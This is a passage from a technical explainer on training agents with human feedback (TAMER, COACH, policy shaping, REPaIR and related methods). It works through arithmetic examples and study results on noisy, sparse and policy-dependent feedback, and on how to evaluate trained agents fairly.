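| Training time, compared with ordinary screen | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
| Time steps | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
| Key presses | +165% (p = 0.034) | +390% (p = 0.016) |
| Lines per game after training (ordinary screen: 926.5) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.267) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

The researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. By the stricter two-tailed test, the reliable findings are that the performance graph made people train longer and the uncertainty graph made them press more keys. Neither difference in lines cleared is close to significance, although the paper's abstract states that the performance graph improved the agents.

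The pattern is still suggestive, because the group that gave the most feedback had the worst agents on average. Li and colleagues found that people who saw the performance graph concentrated their feedback on a narrow range of similar positions. Many of those who saw the uncertainty graph also commented on unusual positions, such as stacks piled high in the middle, which a good player would rarely meet. These trainers may have been trying to shrink the graph's bars instead of improving the agent's play. The researchers compare this to the management saying "you get what you measure".

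For a designer, a graph of performance is the safer of the two, but it requires a score, which is available in a game but may not be for a household robot. A simple confirmation of each signal is useful in any task. The Tetris screen, for example, flashed blue for each positive signal and red for each negative one.

### Reading the teacher's face

Teachers usually give plenty of feedback at first and much less later. Their facial expressions could provide more feedback without extra work for them. In the museum study, Li and colleagues recorded 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 as they trained Mario for up to 15 minutes, and used data from 498 of them. The visitors trained in groups of up to four, mostly family or friends. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, and showed some a leaderboard with the scores of others in the room. In fact, only the key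 presses trained the agents, because reading faces reliably in real time was too difficult.

Afterwards the researchers cut out the two seconds of video around each key press and trained a neural network to tell from the face whether the press had been positive or negative. They tested it on people it had not seen in training:

| What the visitors were told or shown | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
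| Neither | 66% |
| Expressions would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%. The network did best with people who were exaggerating their expressions or competing with their relatives, and worst with those who were simply training the agent, the situation where a designer would most want to use it.

To test whether an agent could learn from the predictions, the researchers replaced each key press in the recorded sessions with the network's prediction. In the first three groups, the resulting agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random signals. In the last group, they scored about 10 points, while agents trained on the true positive and negative signals scored about 20. Both scores are poor, since finishing one level earns 100 points. Agents trained on the original key presses did better in the long run because people could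 press a key several times to show how strongly they felt, and the predictions left that out.

Even this test was easier than practical use would be, because the key presses marked the moments to analyze. A camera can't yet replace the keys. A usable system would have to detect each reaction without them, work out which action caused it, and estimate its strength, all while the agent was running. It would also have to ignore unrelated expressions, such as a smile at a joke across the room.

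### Children and students teaching robots

Imène Tarakli's doctoral thesis, *Teachable Robots for Education* (2025), tests TAMER with younger teachers. Children aged 8 and 9 taught a small humanoid robot French by pressing "correct" or "incorrect" after each of its answers. The analysis covers 53 children, each of whom taught the robot in one of two games and practised alone on a tablet in the other. They were well prepared, since the class had met the robot and taught it the names of fruits together a week earlier, and their teacher had given a lesson on the material two days before the session.

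The children's judgements were right 89% of the time when the robot translated the names of body parts, but only 74% of the time when it had to decide whether words were masculine, feminine or plural. The keys were the same in both games, so the most likely reason for the gap is the children's knowledge of French. In the easier game, they also got faster, going from nearly 13 seconds per answer to about 9 by the end.

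Tarakli concludes that children can guide the robot effectively, but reports no final score for the robot. The robot had only fifteen answers to learn from. In the grammar game, it had to classify six words such as "la" and "les", with three options for each, so each word came up two or three times on average. A robot that tries the options one by one needs two attempts on average to find the right one, and sometimes three, so even with a perfect teacher it could have failed to learn some of the words.

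Another experiment in the thesis, with 143 adults at Bielefeld University in Germany, tested whether teaching a robot makes people trust it more. One group trained a robot to recognise shapes, a second watched someone else train it, a third only heard that training had taken place, and a control group was told nothing. The robot then offered suggestions in a card game, and was programmed to behave the same way for everyone. Those who had trained it felt they had invested more of themselves, but did not trust it significantly more. Trust depended more on people's personalities and on how competent the robot seemed.

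In the last study with human teachers, adults taught a small robot to fetch a cube on a five-by-five grid, once using TAMER with "right" and "wrong" buttons, and once by talking to it. A language model sorted what they said into judgements, corrections and instructions for the next step. To correct the robot, teachers named the right action, rather than asking for a "larger" or "smaller" one as in COACH. Tarakli reports twelve participants, though a graph of the results is labelled as showing ten. Speech led to over 70% more success, and people gave less feedback as the robot improved.

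The success rate in that comparison was measured during training, when the robot followed instructions such as "now go up" regardless of what it had learned. Some of the successes may therefore be due to the person's steering. Measuring how much the robot had learned would require testing it without a teacher.

### How to judge a trained agent

#### Test it without the teacher

A fair test runs the agent with learning turned off and no teacher present. Knox and colleagues saved a copy of each agent every 80 time steps and had each copy play 20 games, because a single game of Tetris depends too much on luck. Comparing the copies also shows whether an agent got worse towards the end of training.

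The agent should be scored on a task reward that it never learned from. TAMER's own predicted reward is unsuitable, since an agent with a lenient teacher would predict high reward for mediocre behaviour. It also helps to score a trivial policy for comparison. In *InterPReT*, one participant's agent drove at an average speed of 7.3, while a policy that only steered left averaged 7.7.

Even a well-chosen score can fail to measure what the teacher wanted. Some of the museum visitors taught Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points, and this lowered their agents' scores. A designer should also ask teachers whether the agent does what they intended, and report the answers separately from the score.

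#### Show every teacher's result

An average score can hide the teachers who failed. In the following invented example, ten people train a cart-pole agent with method A and ten others with method B. The maximum score is 500 steps, and anything below 200 counts as a failure.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 500 (seven teachers), 25, 20, 15 | 290, 300, 310, 320, 330, 330, 340, 350, 360, 370 |
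| Mean | 356 | 330 |
| Median | 500 | 330 |
| Failed teachers | 3 | 0 |

Method A has the better mean and a perfect median, but three of its ten teachers ended up with an agent that drops the pole almost at once. A company that needs one good agent to copy should choose A and keep the best result, but B is the better choice if every customer has to train their own. Ten teachers are too few to prove that B is safe, though. Even if a quarter of all people failed with it, there would be about a 6% chance of finding no failures among ten.

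Real results can closely resemble method A's. Late in the second Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, 23 of the 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. The gap between the best and worst Mountain Car teachers in the original TAMER study suggests a similar pattern. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) plots each participant's results separately, which is practical with only eight people.

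Excluding participants can also hide failures. *InterPReT* removed the participant whose agent did worse than constant left steering as a statistical outlier. Including that person would lower the average speed only from 49.3 to about 48.1, but readers would see that one teacher in 35 had failed completely. The museum study dropped 63 of its 561 visitors, some for good reasons such as missing parental consent, but others because they had misunderstood the instructions or pressed keys at random. A product for the public would have to cope with such people. A report should give results with and without the excluded participants.

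#### Count the teacher's effort

An agent that took an hour to teach is a worse result than one that reached the same score in five minutes. Studies should therefore report the number of signals and the total teaching time, including instructions, practice and abandoned attempts. In the 2013 Tetris study, people who saw the performance graph spent 3.2 times as long on training as those with the ordinary screen, and their agents cleared about a third more lines. Without the times, a reader might conclude that the graph made people better teachers, when it may only have made them more persistent. Comparing saved copies of the agents after equal numbers of signals would help to distinguish these explanations.

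#### Keep people and simulated teachers apart

Simulated teachers are useful for finding faults in a program before people have to teach it, but their results should be reported separately from those of human teachers. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than those trained on people's ratings. That is reassuring for this method, but people used the rating scale in widely different ways, which a single simulated teacher would not reveal.

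A simulated teacher that makes no mistakes can also hide differences between methods. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), two learning programs were hard to tell apart when the teacher was ideal. When the teacher's reasoning was biased, the lessons became longer and one of the programs adapted its responses to the teacher's likely intentions.

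## When feedback is sparse, wrong or misread

A designer can't tell from a badly trained agent what went wrong with its teaching. The teacher may have stopped responding, pressed the wrong key or misjudged the agent's action, or the interface may have recorded a signal that the teacher never gave. Each fault needs a different remedy, so the designer should tell them apart before changing the algorithm.

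### Four faults and their symptoms

| Fault | Example | What it looks like in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher stops responding | The teacher gets tired after ten minutes | Signals become rare in every situation, and the agent stops improving |
| The teacher presses the wrong key | A finger slips from "good" to "bad" | One signal contradicts the others in similar states, and the teacher may try to undo it at once |
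| The teacher misjudges the action | The teacher thinks the car in Mountain Car should always push towards the goal | The signals agree with each other, and the agent gets steadily worse in one kind of situation |
| The interface misreads the signal | A camera takes a look of concentration for anger | The agent seems to ignore the teacher or do the opposite |

A teacher also stops pressing keys when satisfied with the agent. A short test with learning turned off shows whether the agent performs well enough for satisfaction to explain the lack of feedback.

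A designer can tell the other three faults apart by showing the teacher a few recorded moments along with the signals the program stored. If the teacher says "I meant the other key", they slipped. If they stand by a harmful signal, they misjudged the action, and if they never gave the signal, the problem is in the interface.

### One wrong signal in TAMER and in COACH

Suppose the cart's pole is leaning right, and a TAMER agent predicts a reward of 0.2 for pushing right and 0.1 for pushing left. It correctly pushes right, but the teacher presses "bad" by accident. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for "right" falls by 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, to −0.04. The next time the pole leans this way, the agent pushes left. The teacher deliberately presses "bad", and the prediction for "left" falls to −0.12. "Right" now has the higher prediction again, so one correct signal has corrected the agent's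 choice.

Later in training, the same slip might have no visible effect. If the prediction for "right" had reached 0.8, the slip would lower it to 0.44, still well above the prediction for "left". A slip is dangerous when it changes the agent's choice just before the teacher leaves, because TAMER learns nothing from silence and the agent will keep pushing left.

In the worked example for COACH, the agent pushed with 1 newton and the best force was 1.75. After two correct presses of "increase", the force is 1.505 newtons and the advice model H is 0.51. If the teacher then presses "decrease" by mistake, H drops to 0.057, so the step size is only 0.157 and the force falls by 0.08 newtons, to 1.43. The previous correction had moved it by 0.305 newtons. The mistake has a smaller effect because COACH treats a sudden reversal as fine-tuning. The mistake also reduces the next correct step from 0.38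 newtons to 0.22, but that step still more than reverses the error.

An error at the very start takes more presses to correct. When H is 0, a mistaken "decrease" lowers the force from 1 newton to 0.8, and the teacher needs two correct presses to get it back above 1.

A replay buffer makes mistakes last longer, because D-COACH may train on an incorrect label many times before newer corrections push it out. But the buffer also reuses correct labels, so it still helped when Pérez-Dattari and colleagues ran tests with wrong advice.

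*From Action Labels to Sets* attributes part of the problem to the labels, which specify exact actions even though the teacher only indicated a direction. The paper's method, CLIC, turns each correction into a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from the region the accumulated corrections support. In simulations and on real robots, it performed much better with noisy feedback than methods that copy exact labels, and it remained competitive when the feedback was accurate.

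### Why repeated mistakes are worse than random ones

If a teacher's slips are random, correct signals eventually outvote them. Suppose an action deserves +1 and a share p of the signals comes out reversed. The average signal is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If 15% of the feedback has the wrong sign, an action that deserves +1 receives 0.7 on average, and one that deserves −1 receives −0.7. TAMER's predictions move closer together but stay in the right order, which is all the agent needs to choose the better action.

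An agent needs more feedback when more of it is wrong, so an error rate that is harmless in a long session can ruin a short one. With 15% errors, five signals about the same action have a 97% chance of containing more correct ones than wrong ones. With 40% errors, reaching even 95% takes about 65 signals.

None of this helps when the teacher misunderstands the task. A Mountain Car teacher who doesn't realise that the car has to back up to gain momentum will press "bad" every time it backs up, so the average signal for this correct action is −1 however long the session lasts.

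Real teachers make both kinds of mistakes. The children in Tarakli's study made more errors about grammar than about body parts, so their errors depended on the question. People also tend to be too generous, and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines whether a robot's appearance contributes to this.

Most experiments with simulated teachers reverse signals at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines several kinds of error that are more realistic for teachers who compare two stretches of behaviour, such as erring more often when the two look alike. The paper leaves measuring how often non-experts make such errors to future user studies.

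### DQN-TAMER: late, rare and discontinued feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested what happens when several of these problems occur together. Their agent has two neural networks. One learns Q, the predicted return from the task reward, through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called DQN. The other learns Ĥ from the teacher, as in Deep TAMER. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

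α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. The teacher's influence therefore halves about every 6,900 steps, and the agent gradually relies more on the task reward.

The simulated teacher gave only +1 or −1. In the tests with delay, its signal arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent wasn't given these figures and treated all three delays as equally likely. The researchers also varied how often the teacher responded, and in some tests it stopped responding permanently after 30 episodes.

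They compared DQN-TAMER with Deep TAMER, with DQN alone, and with a DQN agent that added the teacher's signals to its task reward. One task was an 8-by-8 maze with the goal five squares from the start, and the other was a small taxi game in which the agent had to pick up a passenger and deliver them. Each result combines 30 runs.

- **Delay:** Adding the signals to the task reward helped DQN when they came at once. When they came late, the benefit disappeared, and the agent did no better than DQN without a teacher.
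- **Rare feedback:** Every method that used the teacher learned more slowly and reached lower scores when the teacher responded less often. Deep TAMER suffered most, since it had nothing else to learn from.
- **Discontinued feedback:** Deep TAMER stopped improving after the teacher left. DQN-TAMER kept improving in both tasks by learning from the task reward.

DQN-TAMER did best overall, but unlike Deep TAMER, it received the task reward as well as human feedback. The tests show that a second source of information protects an agent when the teacher is absent, but they don't show that DQN-TAMER makes better use of the feedback.

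The simulated teacher in the maze could also punish correct moves. It approved of every move that reduced the distance to the goal, counted in squares along the grid, and disapproved of all others. If a wall is in the way, the agent may have to move away from the goal first, which the teacher would punish. Arakawa and colleagues didn't present this as a test of systematic error, but it may be one reason why gradually reducing the teacher's influence helped.

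### When a camera reads the teacher

Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car to find its way through a real maze, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A neural network sorted the expressions into eight categories. The program counted "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The feedback had the wrong sign about 15% of the time, but the car still learned well.

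That fits the arithmetic above, since 15% random errors leave the average signal at 0.7 of its true size. But the test was a demonstration without a comparison group, and the car also received a task reward. The error rate was also lower than in the museum study, where the network misclassified between 22% and 34% of the visitors' reactions to Mario. Such errors may not be random. If a teacher frowns when concentrating, the system may record disapproval just when the agent is doing something difficult.

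The 9.05% error rate of COACH's hand-gesture interface could make nearly half of the signals the agent learns from spurious, because a teacher's hand is usually at rest. Suppose the program reads the hand 1,000 times and the teacher is signalling in only 100 of those readings. If every gesture is equally easy to confuse, the program will read about 91 of the real signals correctly and find about 81 signals in the 900 readings where the teacher wasn't signalling. A designer can reduce the problem by requiring the same gesture in several readings in a row, but this delays the feedback further.

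### Getting more out of each signal

If a teacher responds rarely, each response should carry as much information as possible. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the teacher add an explanation to "bad". It could take two forms:

- **A better action:** "In this state, you should have turned left instead."
- **A better state:** "That action would have been right if you had been over there."

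The agent learns from "bad" in the usual way, then updates again as if the teacher had said "good" to the suggested combination of state and action. It also adjusts its network to represent the praised and criticised combinations differently.

The researchers tested suggestions of a better action and of a better state, using simulated teachers on the cart-pole task, Lunar Lander and a grid world in which the goal moved between episodes. They measured the gap between the agent's performance and a perfect score over all of training, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. Suggesting a better action reduced the gap compared with ordinary TAMER, mainly because the agent learned faster at the start. Suggesting a better state was less useful and worked poorly in some tasks.

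Karalus and Lindner then made the teacher less reliable. When it responded less often, the explanations still helped. In another test, they set its "feedback quality" to 0.75, so it sometimes answered at random. If a quarter of its judgements were coin tosses, only about one in eight would have been wrong, which is a mild test. Suggested actions still beat ordinary TAMER, but suggested states did not. They point out that there are far more states than actions, so a random state is much less likely to be useful than a random action.

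They also tested whether the agent was benefiting only from having more examples. Correct examples unrelated to the current situation helped less than the explanations did, so the connection to the agent's mistake matters.

The study had no human participants and didn't measure how much harder it is to give an explanation than to press a key. An explanation also makes a teacher's misjudgement more harmful. A Mountain Car teacher who wrongly presses "bad" when the car backs up teaches it one false thing, and adding "you should have pushed towards the goal" teaches it a second.

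### Policy shaping: treating signals as votes

Another approach is to work out how far to trust each signal. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) does this with Advise, which assumes each label of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C.

Suppose an action has received r labels of "right" and w labels of "wrong". If the action really is good, the probability of getting those labels is proportional to Cʳ(1−C)ʷ. If it is bad, the two probabilities swap places, giving (1−C)ʳCʷ. Assuming that the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

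P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w

For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Only the difference counts, so twelve votes for and ten against give the same value as two for and none against. An action without labels stays at 0.5.

C determines how quickly the agent becomes confident. A lead of 14 votes at C = 0.55 gives it about the same confidence as a lead of two at C = 0.8. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the formula always gives 0.5.

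When only one action can be best, each action's probability also depends on the labels for the other actions, so a negative label for one makes the rest more likely. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those it has learned from the task reward. For example, if the task reward favours "left" by 0.7 to 0.3 and the teacher's labels favour "right" by 0.94 to 0.06, the products are 0.042 for left and 0.282 for right. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the agent a probability of about 0.87 of going right.

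Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with simulated teachers that varied in how often they answered and how often they were right. They compared it with reward shaping, which adds the teacher's signals to the task reward, and with action biasing, which uses them only to influence which action the agent chooses. The table gives the results for Pac-Man and then Frogger. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the same learner without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum.

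| Simulated teacher | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| Answers 10% of the time, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Answers 50% of the time, right 80% of the time | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Always answers, right 55% of the time | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

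A teacher who rarely gave feedback but was always right helped Advise far more than one who commented on everything and was right 55% of the time. Nearly worthless feedback barely hurt Advise's performance, whereas the other two methods fell well below the baseline in Pac-Man.

Part of that safety comes from information the other methods lacked, because the researchers gave Advise the true value of C. They tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and left those settings unchanged. They also tested Advise with wrong estimates of C when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, Advise made almost no use of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but the researchers warn that too high an estimate can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is very infrequent.

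#### Why repeated mistakes break it

The formula assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors occasionally occur in conveying it. Under that assumption, which fits a slipped finger or a misread gesture, each new label is fresh evidence. When the teacher misjudges the action, however, repeating the label adds no evidence. If the Mountain Car teacher calls the wrong push "right" five times, Δ is 5, and with C = 0.8 the formula gives 99.9% confidence in the wrong action. But all five labels express the same opinion, so if people with such opinions are right 80% of the time, the agent should still be only 80% sure.

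Lowering C only delays the problem. At C = 0.6, the agent is 88% sure after five repetitions and 98% sure after ten. A designer could limit the damage by counting repeated labels from one teacher in the same situation as a single vote, but the agent would lose its protection against slips. Labels from several teachers are better evidence if the teachers don't share the misconception.

### REPaIR: checking the teacher against results

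*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, introduces REPaIR, a method for handling feedback mistakes that depend on the situation. One example in the paper is a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot arm's joints can turn, and so gives good feedback in most positions but bad feedback near the limits.

REPaIR compares the teacher's signals with the total task reward of each episode. For every combination of state, action and signal, it stores the highest total of any episode that contained it. It then converts that total to a value q on a scale from 0, for the lowest total in its records, to 1, for the highest. The trust in a "good" is q, and the trust in a "bad" is 1 − q.

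Suppose the recorded totals run from 0 to 100, and the teacher has pressed "bad" for an action whose best episode totalled 97. Then q is 0.97 and the trust is 0.03. REPaIR compares the trust with two thresholds, which were 0.05 and 0.35 when the researchers combined REPaIR with policy shaping. Since 0.03 is below the lower threshold, REPaIR reverses the signal to "good". If the best episode had totalled 80, the trust would be 0.2, which is between the thresholds, and REPaIR would discard the signal. If it had totalled 50, the trust would be 0.5, which is above both, and REPaIR would keep the signal.

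The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They made the feedback wrong in a randomly chosen set of states, which is closer to a misjudgement than reversing signals at random throughout. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with a task reward, TAMER-P and TAMER-W. TAMER-P sometimes uses the predicted human reward to choose the action, while TAMER-W adds a weighted version of that reward to the predicted return.

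Each original method has a setting for how much to trust the teacher. The researchers tried ten values of it and counted how many of them did significantly worse or better than the version with REPaIR:

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | REPaIR beat 8, lost to 0 | Beat 10, lost to 0 | Beat 10, lost to 0 |
| 80% | Beat 0, lost to 4 | Beat 3, lost to 3 | Beat 5, lost to 2 |
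| 100% | Beat 3, lost to 5 | Beat 1, lost to 6 | Beat 6, lost to 3 |

REPaIR therefore protects well against a very bad teacher, but it can make results worse with a good one. A likely reason is that when a robot takes an unnecessary step on its way to a high score, REPaIR may treat the teacher as unreliable for rightly pressing "bad" at that step. The children in Tarakli's study judged 74% to 89% of answers correctly. For teachers like them, the results give little reason to add REPaIR to either TAMER combination, and somewhat more reason to add it to policy shaping.

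A camera provided the feedback for a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup, and the arm blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. The version with REPaIR scored highest on average, but with only five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

REPaIR also needs a correct task reward, because that reward is its only check on the teacher's feedback. It therefore can't help a TAMER or COACH agent in a task that nobody knows how to score.

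### CANOR COACH: filtering out suspicious signals

*CANOR COACH* (Yuxuan Li, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, presents a filter that works without a task reward. The method extends the neural-network version of Convergent COACH, which learns from approval and disapproval rather than corrective advice, and it handles only discrete actions.

The filter is a second neural network that predicts whether a competent teacher would approve of an action. It starts out with a small set of labels known to be correct. During training, the program repeatedly draws a batch of stored feedback and does the following:

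1. It calculates how surprising each label is to the filter. If the filter gives approval a probability of 0.9, a "good" has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and a "bad" has a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3.
2. It sorts the labels by loss and keeps the least surprising ones. If 30% of the feedback is wrong, it keeps 70% of the batch.
3. It reverses some of the most surprising labels, on the assumption that the opposite is correct.
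4. It trains both the policy and the filter on the resulting batch.

Without the filter, the agent in the cart-pole task learned slowly from unlimited feedback that was 40% wrong. With at most 1,000 such signals, it did much worse and even lost skills it had gained.

The filter helped a lot at moderate error rates. When 30% of the feedback in the cart-pole task was wrong, a version that kept updating the filter but didn't reverse any labels raised the share of correct labels from 70% to about 95%, starting with only 25 correct examples. In Lunar Lander, the complete method also learned to land successfully with 30% errors, while the unfiltered agents did not. At 40%, it still did best but no longer reached the score that counts as success.

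In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) published the method under a new name and added the same filter to Deep TAMER. In the cart-pole task, the filtered Deep TAMER agent learned well with 30% errors in the feedback and much less well with 40%, while the ordinary version did poorly at both error rates.

All these results come from scripted teachers with random errors, and the program was told the error rate in advance. Li also tried to estimate that rate by looking for contradictions, such as opposite labels for the same action in similar states:

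| True error rate | Estimate from 500 signals | Estimate from 5,000 signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 21.8% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

The estimates are usable with 5,000 signals, but the Bowling teachers gave only about a fifth as many in 15 minutes. Worse, a teacher who misjudges the same action every time is consistent, so the method would count those errors as agreement.

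The initial labels offer some protection against such a teacher if they cover the situations the teacher gets wrong. A designer could ask an expert to label 30 or 40 examples before the non-expert starts. When 30% of the initial labels were wrong, the method no longer beat the unfiltered agent. The expert's labels also reflect the expert's standards, so if the teacher deliberately wants something else, such as a slower and gentler ride, the filter may treat that preference as a mistake.

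### Asking only when progress stalls

A teacher who has to watch all the time will eventually stop responding. To save the teacher's attention, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) propose SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. SPARQ tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal, and asks for help when performance has clearly worsened or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The researchers suggest setting that number to the length of one or two typical episodes. After each request SPARQ waits before asking again, and it stops asking after a fixed number of requests.

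They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube:

| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Requests per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ needed half as many requests as an agent that always asked, but so did an agent that asked at random. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, but gives no evidence that a stall is the best moment to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika think random requests did well because the task is simple and help is about equally useful at any time. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks but haven't tested it on them.

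The simulated teacher also did more than a TAMER or COACH teacher would, because it told the agent which action to take whenever the agent asked. SPARQ assumes the teacher's answers are right. If progress has stalled because the teacher misunderstands the task, the agent will ask the same teacher again.

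## When the meaning of feedback changes as the agent improves

A teacher who understands the task and always presses the intended key can still give the agent contradictory labels, because "good" often means "better than what you usually do", and what the agent usually does changes during training. The same action might earn praise in the first minute and disapproval in the tenth. Corrections have a similar problem, because "more" is relative to the agent's action at that moment.

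### The virtual dog

Feedback is policy-dependent if people respond differently to the same action depending on how well the agent currently behaves. To find out whether people give such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog went around them by a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest route around them. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward), with "do nothing" at 0.

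The feedback had no effect, because the dog followed a script. Each participant saw two episodes of bad, alright or good behaviour, then a third in which every dog behaved "alright". The researchers compared the ratings of the first step in that third episode, which was the same for everyone:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
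| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it if it wasn't. Feedback from the "bad" group differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, which could be due to fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why one group rewarded a step that the others punished.

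The paper doesn't state how many people took part, and the ratings varied widely within each group. The results also suggest that people don't judge behaviour only by comparing it with earlier behaviour. If they did, those who had seen nothing but "alright" behaviour would have rated more of the same at about 0. These people may also have held the dog to a fixed standard, or lost patience with it after it ignored two episodes of feedback.

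### How shifting praise misleads a reward model

Suppose a teacher thinks a weak push of the cart is worth 2 points, a medium push 6 and a strong push 8, and rates each push by how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual one:

| Agent's usual push | Rating of a weak push | Rating of a medium push | Rating of a strong push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| Medium | −4 | 0 | +2 |
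| Strong | −6 | −2 | 0 |

Every row ranks the pushes correctly, but TAMER's reward model doesn't record which row a label came from. Suppose an agent that usually pushes weakly switches to the medium push and gets +4 five times before the teacher comes to expect that push. The agent then tries the strong push by chance and gets +2. If the reward model learns the average label for each push, it predicts 4 for medium and 2 for strong, so the agent returns to the medium push.

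If the teacher now expects the strong push, they give each medium one −2. It takes three such punishments to lower the medium push's average to 1.75, just below the prediction for the strong one. More early praise would have made the mistake harder to undo, whereas random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

A replay buffer makes this problem worse by keeping old labels that newer feedback would otherwise gradually replace. Pref-GUIDE reduces the problem by comparing scores given only a few seconds apart, since the agent's behaviour hardly changes in that time.

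### Convergent COACH: feedback as an advantage

Convergent COACH is designed for teachers who compare each action with the agent's usual behaviour. It treats their feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows the policy from s onward, which is the average of the Q values in s weighted by how often the agent chooses each action there.

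Suppose weak, medium and strong pushes have Q values of 2, 6 and 8. An agent that pushes weakly 80% of the time and chooses the other two 10% of the time each has V = 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 3, so a medium push has an advantage of 6 − 3 = +3. Once the agent pushes strongly 80% of the time and chooses the other two 10% each, V rises to 7.2 and the advantage of a medium push falls to −1.2. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar case with three actions to show that a teacher may sensibly reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later.

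Over the same period, the advantage of the strong push falls from +5 to +0.8, and it approaches zero as the agent comes to choose that push every time. A teacher who gradually stops praising good behaviour is therefore giving the right feedback, and doesn't need to signal the end of training.

#### The update

Actor-critic methods normally use a learned critic to estimate the advantage. In Convergent COACH the teacher replaces the critic, and the feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

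change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, ∇π(s,a) is the direction to change θ to raise that probability, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by π(s,a) gives more weight to each signal about a rare action, because the agent gets feedback on rare actions less often.

Suppose the policy stores a preference for each push, and a push's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its preference. The agent makes a medium push, which had a 10% probability, and the teacher gives +3. With α = 0.1, the preference for medium rises by 0.1 × 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27. The preference for weak falls by 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the preference for strong falls by 0.03. The probability of a medium push rises from 10% to about 15%, and the probability of a weak push falls from 80% to 73%.

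If the teacher later gives the medium push feedback of −1.2, the same rule makes the agent less likely to choose that push. The earlier praise doesn't slow this change, because the method keeps no average of past labels. Silence counts as 0 and changes nothing.

#### What the convergence result assumes

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical result about these updates. If the feedback equals, on average, Q(s,a) minus some quantity that depends only on the state, the updates raise the expected return until the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Both the advantage and the advantage plus a constant meet this condition, so a teacher who is equally overgenerous towards every action in a state doesn't change where the policy ends up. The result also assumes that the starting states always come from the same distribution and that the agent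 chooses actions according to its current policy.

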